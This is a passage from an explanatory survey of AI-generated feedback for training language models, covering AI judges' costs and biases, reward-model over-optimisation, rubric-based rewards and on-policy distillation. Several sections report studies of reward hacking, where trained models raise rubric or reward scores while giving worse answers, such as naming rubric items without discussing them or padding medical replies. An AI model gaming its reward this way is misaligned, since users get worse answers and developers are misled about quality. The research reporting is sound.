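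Copying also requires a stronger model. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator relies on one too, and that developers of the most capable models won't have one. Lee and colleagues tested a case closer to this situation by having PaLM 2 XS score responses from 1 to 10 and using the scores directly as rewards, without a separate reward model. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, yet people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. Some of this gain could come from longer responses, since the same method's win rate on summaries fell from 74% to 65% after adjusting for length. Still, the result is evidence against the view that AI feedback only transfers ability from a stronger model.

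Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Xu and colleagues' experiment with Claude-2's edits is consistent with the objection, since nearly all of the gain came from a stronger model's corrections. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback. Meanwhile, according to Lambert, developers first used AI judges to make preference labels cheaper, and now also use them to evaluate finished models and supply rewards for tasks without checkable answers.

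### What an AI comparison costs

To compare two responses, an AI judge has to process its instructions, the prompt and both responses. Suppose that comes to 1,500 tokens, and the judge writes 200 tokens of explanation and verdict. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one call costs

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 2 + 200 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.005 \text{ dollars}$$

or half a cent. Judging the pair in both orders costs one cent. The table compares this with estimates from 2023.

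| Estimate | AI comparison | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo, both orders | 1.3 cents | |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 prices, both orders | 6 cents | 67 cents |
| Dubois and colleagues, simulated crowd | 1.2 cents | 30 cents |
| Example above, both orders | 1 cent | |
| The same, with 3,000 output tokens per call | 6.6 cents | |

Bansal and colleagues paid $600 for their 46,500 comparisons. At one cent each, the same number would cost $465, a modest saving. But they chose GPT-3.5-Turbo because it was 20 times cheaper than GPT-4, which would have cost around $12,000. Their responses were also at most 128 tokens long, so each call had less text to process than in the example.

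Much of this saving is lost when the judge reasons at length before answering, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. At 3,000 output tokens per call, comparing two responses in both orders costs more than Lee and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in 2023, but still far less than paying a person to compare them.

The human prices vary because they come from different sources. Lee and colleagues multiplied the 304 words in an average comparison by Google's list price for labelling, while Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour. Lee and colleagues note that their estimate excludes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts or setting up the AI judge.

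An AI comparison can also cost more than an AI answer, whereas human comparisons cost less than human-written answers. At the prices above, writing a 600-token answer to a 300-token prompt costs 0.66 cents, less than judging two such answers in both orders. This strengthens Sharma and colleagues' case for copying a better model's answers when one is available.

The cost also depends on how often the judge runs. Labelling 50,000 pairs for a reward model costs $500 at one cent each, and the reward model then scores new responses cheaply. If the judge instead scores every response during reinforcement learning, judging a million responses costs $5,000 at half a cent each.

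### Mistakes that AI judges repeat

AI judges can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so for 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S for 21% and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, for 56%. Random choice would give 50%, so the order influenced the smallest model at least as much as the summaries did. In the pairs where a model chose the same position twice, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary and the two smaller ones the second.

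Position bias is easy to correct by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which is why the costs above include two calls. If position alone determined the choice, the average tends towards a tie, so the developer pays for two calls and learns almost nothing about that pair.

Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. In AlpacaFarm, both the simulated annotators and the crowdworkers preferred longer answers. Picking the best of 16 responses with a reward model trained on such preferences roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. But Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged them. Their 128-token limit may have left little room for padding.

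An AI judge might also favour its own outputs, or those of closely related models. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, most of them based on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, gave both models higher win rates than people did.

| Model compared with Davinci-003 | Win rate, AI judging | Win rate, people judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Small model before preference training | 36.7% | 44.3% |
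| Davinci-001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |

The first two rows could reflect favouritism, or AI judges choosing less randomly than people. Random choices pull win rates towards 50%, so judges who choose less randomly will give good models higher rates and bad models lower ones, even if they have no favourites. This would also explain why the AI judges gave the two weaker models lower win rates than people did. Telling the two explanations apart would require pairs of responses that people consider equally good, with one response in each pair from the judge's own model family.

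When a judge can't work out the right answer, it relies mostly on tone and layout, so confident wrong answers can mislead it. Asking the judge to explain its verdict doesn't always help. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, PaLM 2 L rejected a summary for claiming that someone's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary had referred to her "lack of college graduation". Explanations still raised agreement with people by one or two points on most tasks, but sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement.

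Newer judges are much better at some of this, especially finding errors in mathematics, where reasoning models clearly beat conventional reward models. Their accuracy still depends on what they are judging. On Jeong and colleagues' medical notes, GPT-5.5 was fairly good at spotting unsupported edits but agreed with experts only about half the time on which edits reflected a clinician's personal habits. A developer would be wise to test a judge on its intended task before relying on its benchmark scores.

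### Mistakes that people share

Human judges can be too impressed by a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) generated answers with different levels of assertiveness and complexity and asked people to rate them and mark their errors. Assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and they preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. An answer that firmly dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899 could therefore be rated above a hesitant one that gives the correct year, 1889.

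The research also produced preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. If so, the bias gets worse over time, because later annotators will judge answers that are more assertive.

Some human mistakes come from the instructions. Anthropic's workers rewarded evasive answers because they had been asked only about harm, and adding more workers with the same instructions would not have fixed that. Other mistakes come from a lack of knowledge or care. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, even though most of the instructions were fairly simple. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts for medicine, law and employment, where an AI judge's biases could do serious harm.

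People also get tired, and they often change their minds when they repeat a comparison. An AI judge can be set to give the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong.

### More labels remove noise but not bias

If mistakes are random, a reward model can learn the right preference from enough of them. To imitate human inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated labels at random. Suppose that 90% of the original labels favour accurate answers over inaccurate ones. After the flips, 70% still do:

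$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

The Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, so the signal is weaker, but the more accurate response still scores higher. A developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

A systematic mistake doesn't shrink in this way. Suppose that a long answer and a short answer are equally good, so an ideal judge would choose the long one half the time, but an AI judge chooses it 60% of the time. Its bias $b$ is 0.1. If a developer uses $n$ independent labels to estimate how often the long answer should win, the expected squared error is

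$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge chooses the long answer. The second term falls towards zero as $n$ grows, but the first stays at 0.01. Unbiased people have no first term, and their $p$ is 0.5, so they reach the same error with just 25 labels. At 30 cents each, those cost $7.50. Spending $7.50 on AI labels at one cent each buys 750 of them, but the error is still slightly above 0.01.

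This example favors human labelers, who often prefer longer answers themselves. If they chose the long answer 60% of the time too, their labels would have no advantage. The example also covers only one question. A reward model has to learn thousands of things, and cheap labels are valuable for the many questions on which the judge has little bias.

Using several judges or prompts helps only with the mistakes they don't share. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was more robust when they picked one of 16 principles at random for each label than when they used the same principle for every label. But the same model applied all 16, so any bias that didn't depend on the wording of the principle would have remained.

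Checking an AI judge against ordinary human labels can miss biases that the judge shares with people. If both prefer long, confident answers, their agreement will be high, and making the judge more biased toward such answers could even raise agreement. A better check would use labels from experts who have verified the facts, or pairs of answers matched for length and tone.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

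Reinforcement learning makes small errors in a reward model more serious because it searches for responses that score highly, including those that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without having to pay for huge numbers of human labels. They treated one reward model as the "gold standard" and used it to label comparisons. They trained a second reward model on those labels, optimised responses against the second, and checked them with the first. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score followed the formula

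$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things like the size of the second reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance. Here is an example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

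| Distance $d$ | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

A developer who sees only the second reward model's score has no obvious reason to stop at a distance of 2.7.

The gold reward model is also the test, so it is unbiased by definition, and the decline comes entirely from the second model's failure to copy it perfectly. Collecting more labels can make the copy more accurate, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the size of the improvement. With real feedback, there is also a gap between the judge's preferences and what the developer wants. More labels can't narrow that gap, because even a perfect copy of the judge would have the judge's biases.

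AlpacaFarm shows why the second gap is easy to miss. Win rates rose and then fell as training continued with labels from people or from the noisy simulated crowd, but they didn't fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4's labels were more consistent. A GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a human label, so the reward model was trained on less noisy data. But GPT-4 also evaluated the models trained on its labels, so any bias present in both its labels and its evaluations would have counted as an improvement. The result shows that less noise delays over-optimisation of the reward model, but it provides little evidence about whether people would have liked the later answers.

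Bai and colleagues found that over-optimised models responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Such phrases might have helped in some conversations, but the reward model evidently scored them highly in almost all. Part of the remedy was to make the labels less confident. The judge usually gave one option a probability close to 1 when it reasoned before answering, so they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained model's responses less extreme.

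Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods and found that win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, following the same formula. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models were more likely to rely on length as a sign of quality.

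Lee and colleagues' direct scoring removes the first gap in another way. The AI judge scores each response itself, so there is no separate reward model to go out of date as the policy changes. In a summarization test, people preferred this version 60% of the time over one that used a reward model trained on the same judge's labels, or 56% after adjusting for length. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge. Lee and colleagues chose which version of each policy to keep by having a language model compare its responses with the starting model's and by reading a dozen examples themselves. The human check is the more useful safeguard against a bias that AI judges share.

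## What changes when a response is graded against a list of criteria?

When an AI judge gives a response one overall score, the developer has little control over what the score depends on. A list of criteria gives the developer more control because the judge checks each criterion separately, such as whether the response gives the right date or answers the question. Each verdict still applies to the whole response. Lists have made AI judges more useful for training, but developers usually add the verdicts into one reward, and models have learned to raise that total while giving worse answers.

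### From fixed attributes to rubrics

Early lists of criteria were the same for every prompt. For UltraFeedback, an AI judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the average became the response's score. For HelpSteer2, people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

General attributes such as complexity leave a lot to interpretation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), none of five AI judges gave any of 90 HelpSteer2 responses one of the top two levels for complexity, although the human labels put 10 of them at the second-highest level. Guessing the same level for every response produced more exact matches with the human labels than any judge did. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since the annotators may have applied the levels differently from how they were defined in writing.

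A rubric avoids some of this vagueness by listing criteria for a particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs in the first four hours of treatment. The criteria with the most weight require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. One with less weight requires an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

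### What the total leaves out

The usual reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. This is a possible rubric for the Eiffel Tower answer that gives the opening year as 1899.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
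| Explains why the tower was built | 5 | Yes |
| Gives the opening year as 1889 | 3 | No |
| Has no more than six sentences | 2 | Yes |

The reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. With these weights, a person who had the rubric could tell from a score of 0.7 that the year was wrong. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous even with the rubric, because the answer might meet only the first criterion or only the other two.

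The training algorithm receives only the overall score, not the result for each criterion, so the feedback is still sparse however long the rubric is. Many rubric experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is based on this comparison. If the average is 0.5, the answer above is better than average, so training makes all of its tokens more likely, including "1899".

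Some criteria do not help to compare the sampled responses, because all the responses meet them or all miss them. *RuACT* (2026) examined the training of a small model on medical prompts and found that all the responses met the criterion in 36% of prompt-criterion pairs and all missed it in 25%. At those rates, only about four criteria in a list of ten would distinguish between responses.

### Does a list improve training?

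Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, without using a formula to combine the criteria. They trained on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the table shows scores on 1,000 others. When there was a reference answer, either the judge or the model that wrote the rubric received it.

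| Basis for the judge's score | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, about as much as the rubric alone. The weakest rubric method in Gunjal and colleagues' paper beat scoring with a reference by 0.3 points, which is too small a lead to be meaningful, although they call it significant. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, and rubrics written by a model with a good answer to work from were about as useful.

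HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the test resembles the training. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use rubrics. On that test, the advantage of rubric grading over general impressions was smaller, at most 7% in relative terms.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to produce preferences for DPO. For each of 130,000 user requests, a 72-billion-parameter model read answers of varying quality, worked out how they could fail, and then wrote yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two new answers to each request, and the larger model scored both on every question. Small programs helped check things like required words. The answer with the higher weighted average score was preferred.

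| Test | Before training | One overall AI score | Four AI attribute ratings | Skywork reward model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | 72.5 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (share of constraints met) | 82.6 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
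| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The best evidence for checklists is the comparison with one overall score, because the same judge produced both. The checklist led by about 3 to 8 points on every test, though the programs account for some of that lead. The claim in the paper's title is harder to support, because checklists did better than the Skywork reward model on the first three tests, which count how many instructions a response follows, but worse on the last two, which measure general preference. As with ratings and comparisons, each kind of feedback did best on the tests that resembled it.

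### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation, and a language model checks each response against them.

Grading against criteria changes the cost because people write each criterion once and an AI model can apply it to any number of responses. Suppose a physician charges $120 an hour and takes half an hour to write ten criteria for a prompt, or five minutes to grade one response. If each AI call costs half a cent and checks one response against one criterion, the costs for one prompt are as follows.

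| Responses to grade | Physician grades each one | Physician writes criteria, AI applies them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $60.05 |
| 16 | $160 | $60.80 |
| 160 | $1,600 | $68 |

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses each time a prompt came up in training, so the cost of writing a rubric would be recovered the first time its prompt was used. The criteria can also be reused after the experiment they were written for. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, which took 41,180 requests to GPT-4.1. At half a cent per request, the grading would cost about $200.

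AI grading can still take a lot of compute when the judge scores each question repeatedly. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores per question, which took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Using five scores reduced the time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, although results on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Sending each criterion's credit to its own tokens

A developer can also keep the verdicts separate and try to match each one to the tokens that decided it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, do this without any token labels. Suppose one criterion is that the response must end with a particular phrase. The model processes its finished response twice, once with that instruction in the prompt and once without it. The relevance $q_t$ of token $t$ is the difference between the model's predictions at that point in the two passes. If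 $\bar q$ is the average relevance over the response, the criterion's advantage at token $t$ is multiplied by

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, as in the main experiments, a token with three times the average relevance gets twice the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half. The weights average to one, so the response's total credit stays the same. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, the required end phrase made up 4% of the tokens but received 40% of the relevance.

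The baseline, GDPO, also calculates a separate advantage for each criterion but spreads it evenly over the response. The scores are averages across several benchmarks.

| Task and model | Criteria per response | Spread evenly | Assigned by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen3-4B | 5 to 13 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 to 13 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
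| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 | 71.6 | 73.2 |

Zhai and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the number of criteria, and cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, one of the instruction-following tests. But the average gains are larger for database queries, which have fewer criteria, than for instruction following.

Which tokens receive the credit seems to matter. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered the 7-billion-parameter database model's score to 71.0, slightly below the score from spreading credit evenly. Using one set of weights for all the criteria gave 72.6. Locating the important tokens therefore accounts for about 1 point of the gain, and treating each criterion separately accounts for another 0.6.

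For tool calling, with two criteria, the final scores were close to those from even spreading, but learning was much faster at first. After ten training steps, the smaller model used the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% under even spreading. Each step took 10% to 20% longer.

Programs checked almost all of these criteria during training, and Zhai and colleagues leave criteria that need an AI judge for later work. On AdvancedIF, a test with human-written rubrics, the gains in fully correct responses were only 0.5 and 0.1 points. Mistaken verdicts could also do more harm when they are applied to particular tokens. *CriPO* (2026), which also uses a separate signal for each criterion, lists missing and wrongly scored criteria among its limitations.

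### Errors on single criteria

AI graders make many mistakes on single criteria, but so do people. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that on HealthBench items, AI graders' agreement with physicians scored 0.667 to 0.674, where 1 is perfect, while physicians' agreement with each other scored 0.728. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found higher agreement between AI and physicians on a Chinese benchmark, with scores of 0.81 and 0.84 for two groups of physicians.

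*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studied what happens when a model trains on grades that contain these mistakes. It compared cheaper judges with three leading models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini gave credit on 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria where a majority of the three leading models did not. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, did so on about 5% of criteria in both fields.

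Training made the weaker judge's errors more common. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. GPT-4o-mini's errors cast some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench, because the same model supplied both their training rewards and their test scores.

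Three leading models can share mistakes too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

### Meeting the wording only

Many of the errors Mahmoud and colleagues found involved responses that almost met a criterion. In about a third of cases, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In the others, the judge inferred something the response never stated, or accepted a related idea or general topic in place of the specific claim.

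A loosely worded criterion can cause the same problem even with a perfect judge. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to improve their Spanish. Criteria based on a literal reading of the request reward lists of beginner vocabulary, even if the context shows that the user is more advanced. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The team added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

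*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training, by editing answers to 300 medical questions and recording the change in a weighted-sum reward. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, so an answer that lost its key recommendation but mentioned one extra item could still receive a higher reward.

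### When the list omits what matters

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content.

A stronger judge doesn't fix this. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three leading models rated the trained model's answers higher on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher on 78% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

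*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies the weighted sum as the cause instead. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

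| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With a weighted sum, the model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the reply was more than 10,000 characters long.

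In an all-or-nothing group, easy criteria can't make up for a missed one. If the first two Eiffel Tower criteria formed a group, a response with the wrong year would lose all eight of their points, and its reward would be 0.2 instead of 0.7. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Summing separate criteria therefore explains part of the loss, but about two thirds of it remained. Gaps in the criteria probably explain much of the rest, because none of the original criteria penalised burying the urgent advice under other material.

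The damage also depends on the task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and rose by 16 points in writing.

Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps in rubrics directly. *Rubricon* (2026) generates a response to satisfy the current rubric, asks a reviewer what is still missing, and turns the valid objections into new criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a score for whether each piece of content is necessary and correct, which penalises padding without a separate criterion for each kind.

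In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitation worked better in medicine than any of the rubric rewards. Fine-tuning the original model on example responses from the rubric dataset raised its appropriateness score to 66.3. The fine-tuned model scored 35.1 on the full HealthBench test, against 34.7 for the best rubric reward, but lost more than 5 points on medical exam questions. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating good answers can work at least as well as training on a judge's verdicts.

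## What does a model learn from a teacher that scores every token?

A student model that imitates good answers learns only from text that someone else wrote, so it gets no practice at dealing with its own mistakes. Its medical scores don't show this weakness. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the response and a teacher model score every token. In mathematics, this has taken far less compute than reinforcement learning, provided that a good teacher already exists. But the student also copies the teacher's faults, and several papers from 2026 found that many of the scores have little to do with the student's mistakes.

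### How the scoring works

The student first writes a response in the usual way. The teacher then processes the finished text in a single pass and outputs the probability it would have given to each token at that point. A token's advantage is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

These advantages then go into an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Suppose the student has written "The Eiffel Tower opened in" and is about to write the year.

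| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1899" | 0.6 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| "1889" | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |

The student's token gets −2.30 if it writes "1899" and +0.69 if it writes "1889". A token gets zero if the student and teacher give it the same probability. GRPO would instead give every token in the answer the same advantage.

The teacher can also score tokens that the student didn't write, but this uses more memory. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring only the written token worked about as well as scoring the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens at each position.

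A token's score measures how much less likely the token is for the teacher than for the student, given the text so far, not whether it is right. Thinking Machines gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic and got a different number. A much larger teacher penalised the phrases that started the arithmetic but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the reasoning before it. The scores therefore help locate where a response went wrong, but the last token's score can't be used to check the answer.

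### Why not copy the teacher's text?

Ordinary distillation fine-tunes the student on responses that the teacher wrote. If the teacher never writes "1899", those responses contain no example of how to continue after it. When the student makes an early mistake, it then has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. In on-policy distillation, the training data includes the student's own mistakes.

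Training a model to imitate responses can harm it even when the responses are its own. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unedited responses, its instruction-following score fell. The company's explanation is that any finite batch of responses differs slightly from the model's overall behaviour, so each update changes the model a little, and eventually it is training on responses it would no longer produce.

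The disadvantage of on-policy distillation is that the student can only learn from tokens it sometimes produces. If the student never wrote "1889", the teacher could never reward it. Developers therefore usually start with imitation, which can introduce new facts and habits, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

### A tenth of the GPU hours

The best-known comparison is in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team tried reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, each starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to imitate a teacher's responses.

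| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME'25 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. According to the report, it also widened the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, the distilled model solved 93.3% of AIME'24 and 86.7% of AIME'25, up from 90.0% and 83.3%, while reinforcement learning changed neither figure. But each exam has only 30 problems, so the distilled model solved just one more problem on each.

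Thinking Machines reproduced the approach in October 2025. Its student scored 60% on AIME'24 after imitating 400,000 responses, then reached 70% in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates that reaching 70% by imitation alone would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. It didn't train a student that way, but extended the trend from the first 400,000 examples to estimate that about 2 million would be needed.

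The range depends on whether the teacher has to write the additional examples. On-policy distillation took about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and training on the additional examples would have taken about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$, which is 9 times as many. If the teacher also had to write them, the total would be 30 times as many. Both ratios leave out the initial 400,000 examples, which both methods need. Including those reduces the overall saving to about 3.4 to 4.4 times.

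Neither the Qwen figures nor these include the compute used to make the teacher. This omission matters most for Thinking Machines' largest claim, a 50- to 100-fold saving in compute. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Each distillation step also took less compute because it used shorter responses and smaller batches. But a developer without a teacher would have to do both runs. The experiment shows how little compute it takes to copy a skill that a model has already learned through reinforcement learning, which is most useful to a developer who wants to pass one model's skills to several others.

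On-policy distillation can also work with very few prompts. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 of its own responses to a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24. The training was very sample-efficient in prompts, but not in generated responses.

Several recent open models use on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues name Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5, the last two described in 2026 reports. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also cites the report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose title includes "multi-domain on-policy distillation". These pipelines also use imitation and reinforcement learning, so their results don't isolate what distillation contributed.

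### Is the reward "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by behaving in ways the teacher finds probable. That is true in a useful sense. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose the student gives a combined probability of 0.1 to all other tokens and the teacher gives them 0.34. If we treat them as one token, the student's average advantage is

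$$0.6 \times (-2.30) + 0.3 \times 0.69 + 0.1 \times 1.22 \approx -1.05$$

This average is the negative of the KL divergence between the two models at that position, so it is never above zero and equals zero only when their probabilities match. A student therefore can't raise its score by adding harmless sentences, which models did when developers summed step scores.

The teacher's scores can still rise while the model gets worse at what developers wanted, which is what they usually call reward hacking. Li and colleagues took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled its own earlier version back into it. The student lost almost all of its gains. It fell to about the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. In both cases, the method made the student resemble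 the teacher, as it is designed to do.

*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a related problem. If the answer isn't checked, an imperfect teacher can reward tokens that look sensible in context but belong to a wrong solution. The paper therefore adds the result of an answer check to the teacher's scores, and reports that this made training more stable and improved results.

The teacher's scores are also noisy, because it has to score text it wouldn't have written. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* attributes most of the benefit to making unlikely tokens less likely, and only a small part to the teacher's guidance. If so, a developer could get some of the improvement without a teacher, and the paper proposes a method to do this.

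### A model that marks its own work

A company training its most capable model has no stronger teacher to use. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the model be its own teacher by giving it extra information. The model writes a program, and running it produces an error message, such as a division by zero on line 73. The same model then scores the original program with the feedback $f$ added to its prompt:

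$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues score tokens in the same way, but use a user's reply instead of the error message. When a task returns only pass or fail, the method, called SDPO, uses one of the model's own correct solutions to the same problem as the extra information. The scoring adds little computation because the model doesn't have to generate new text.

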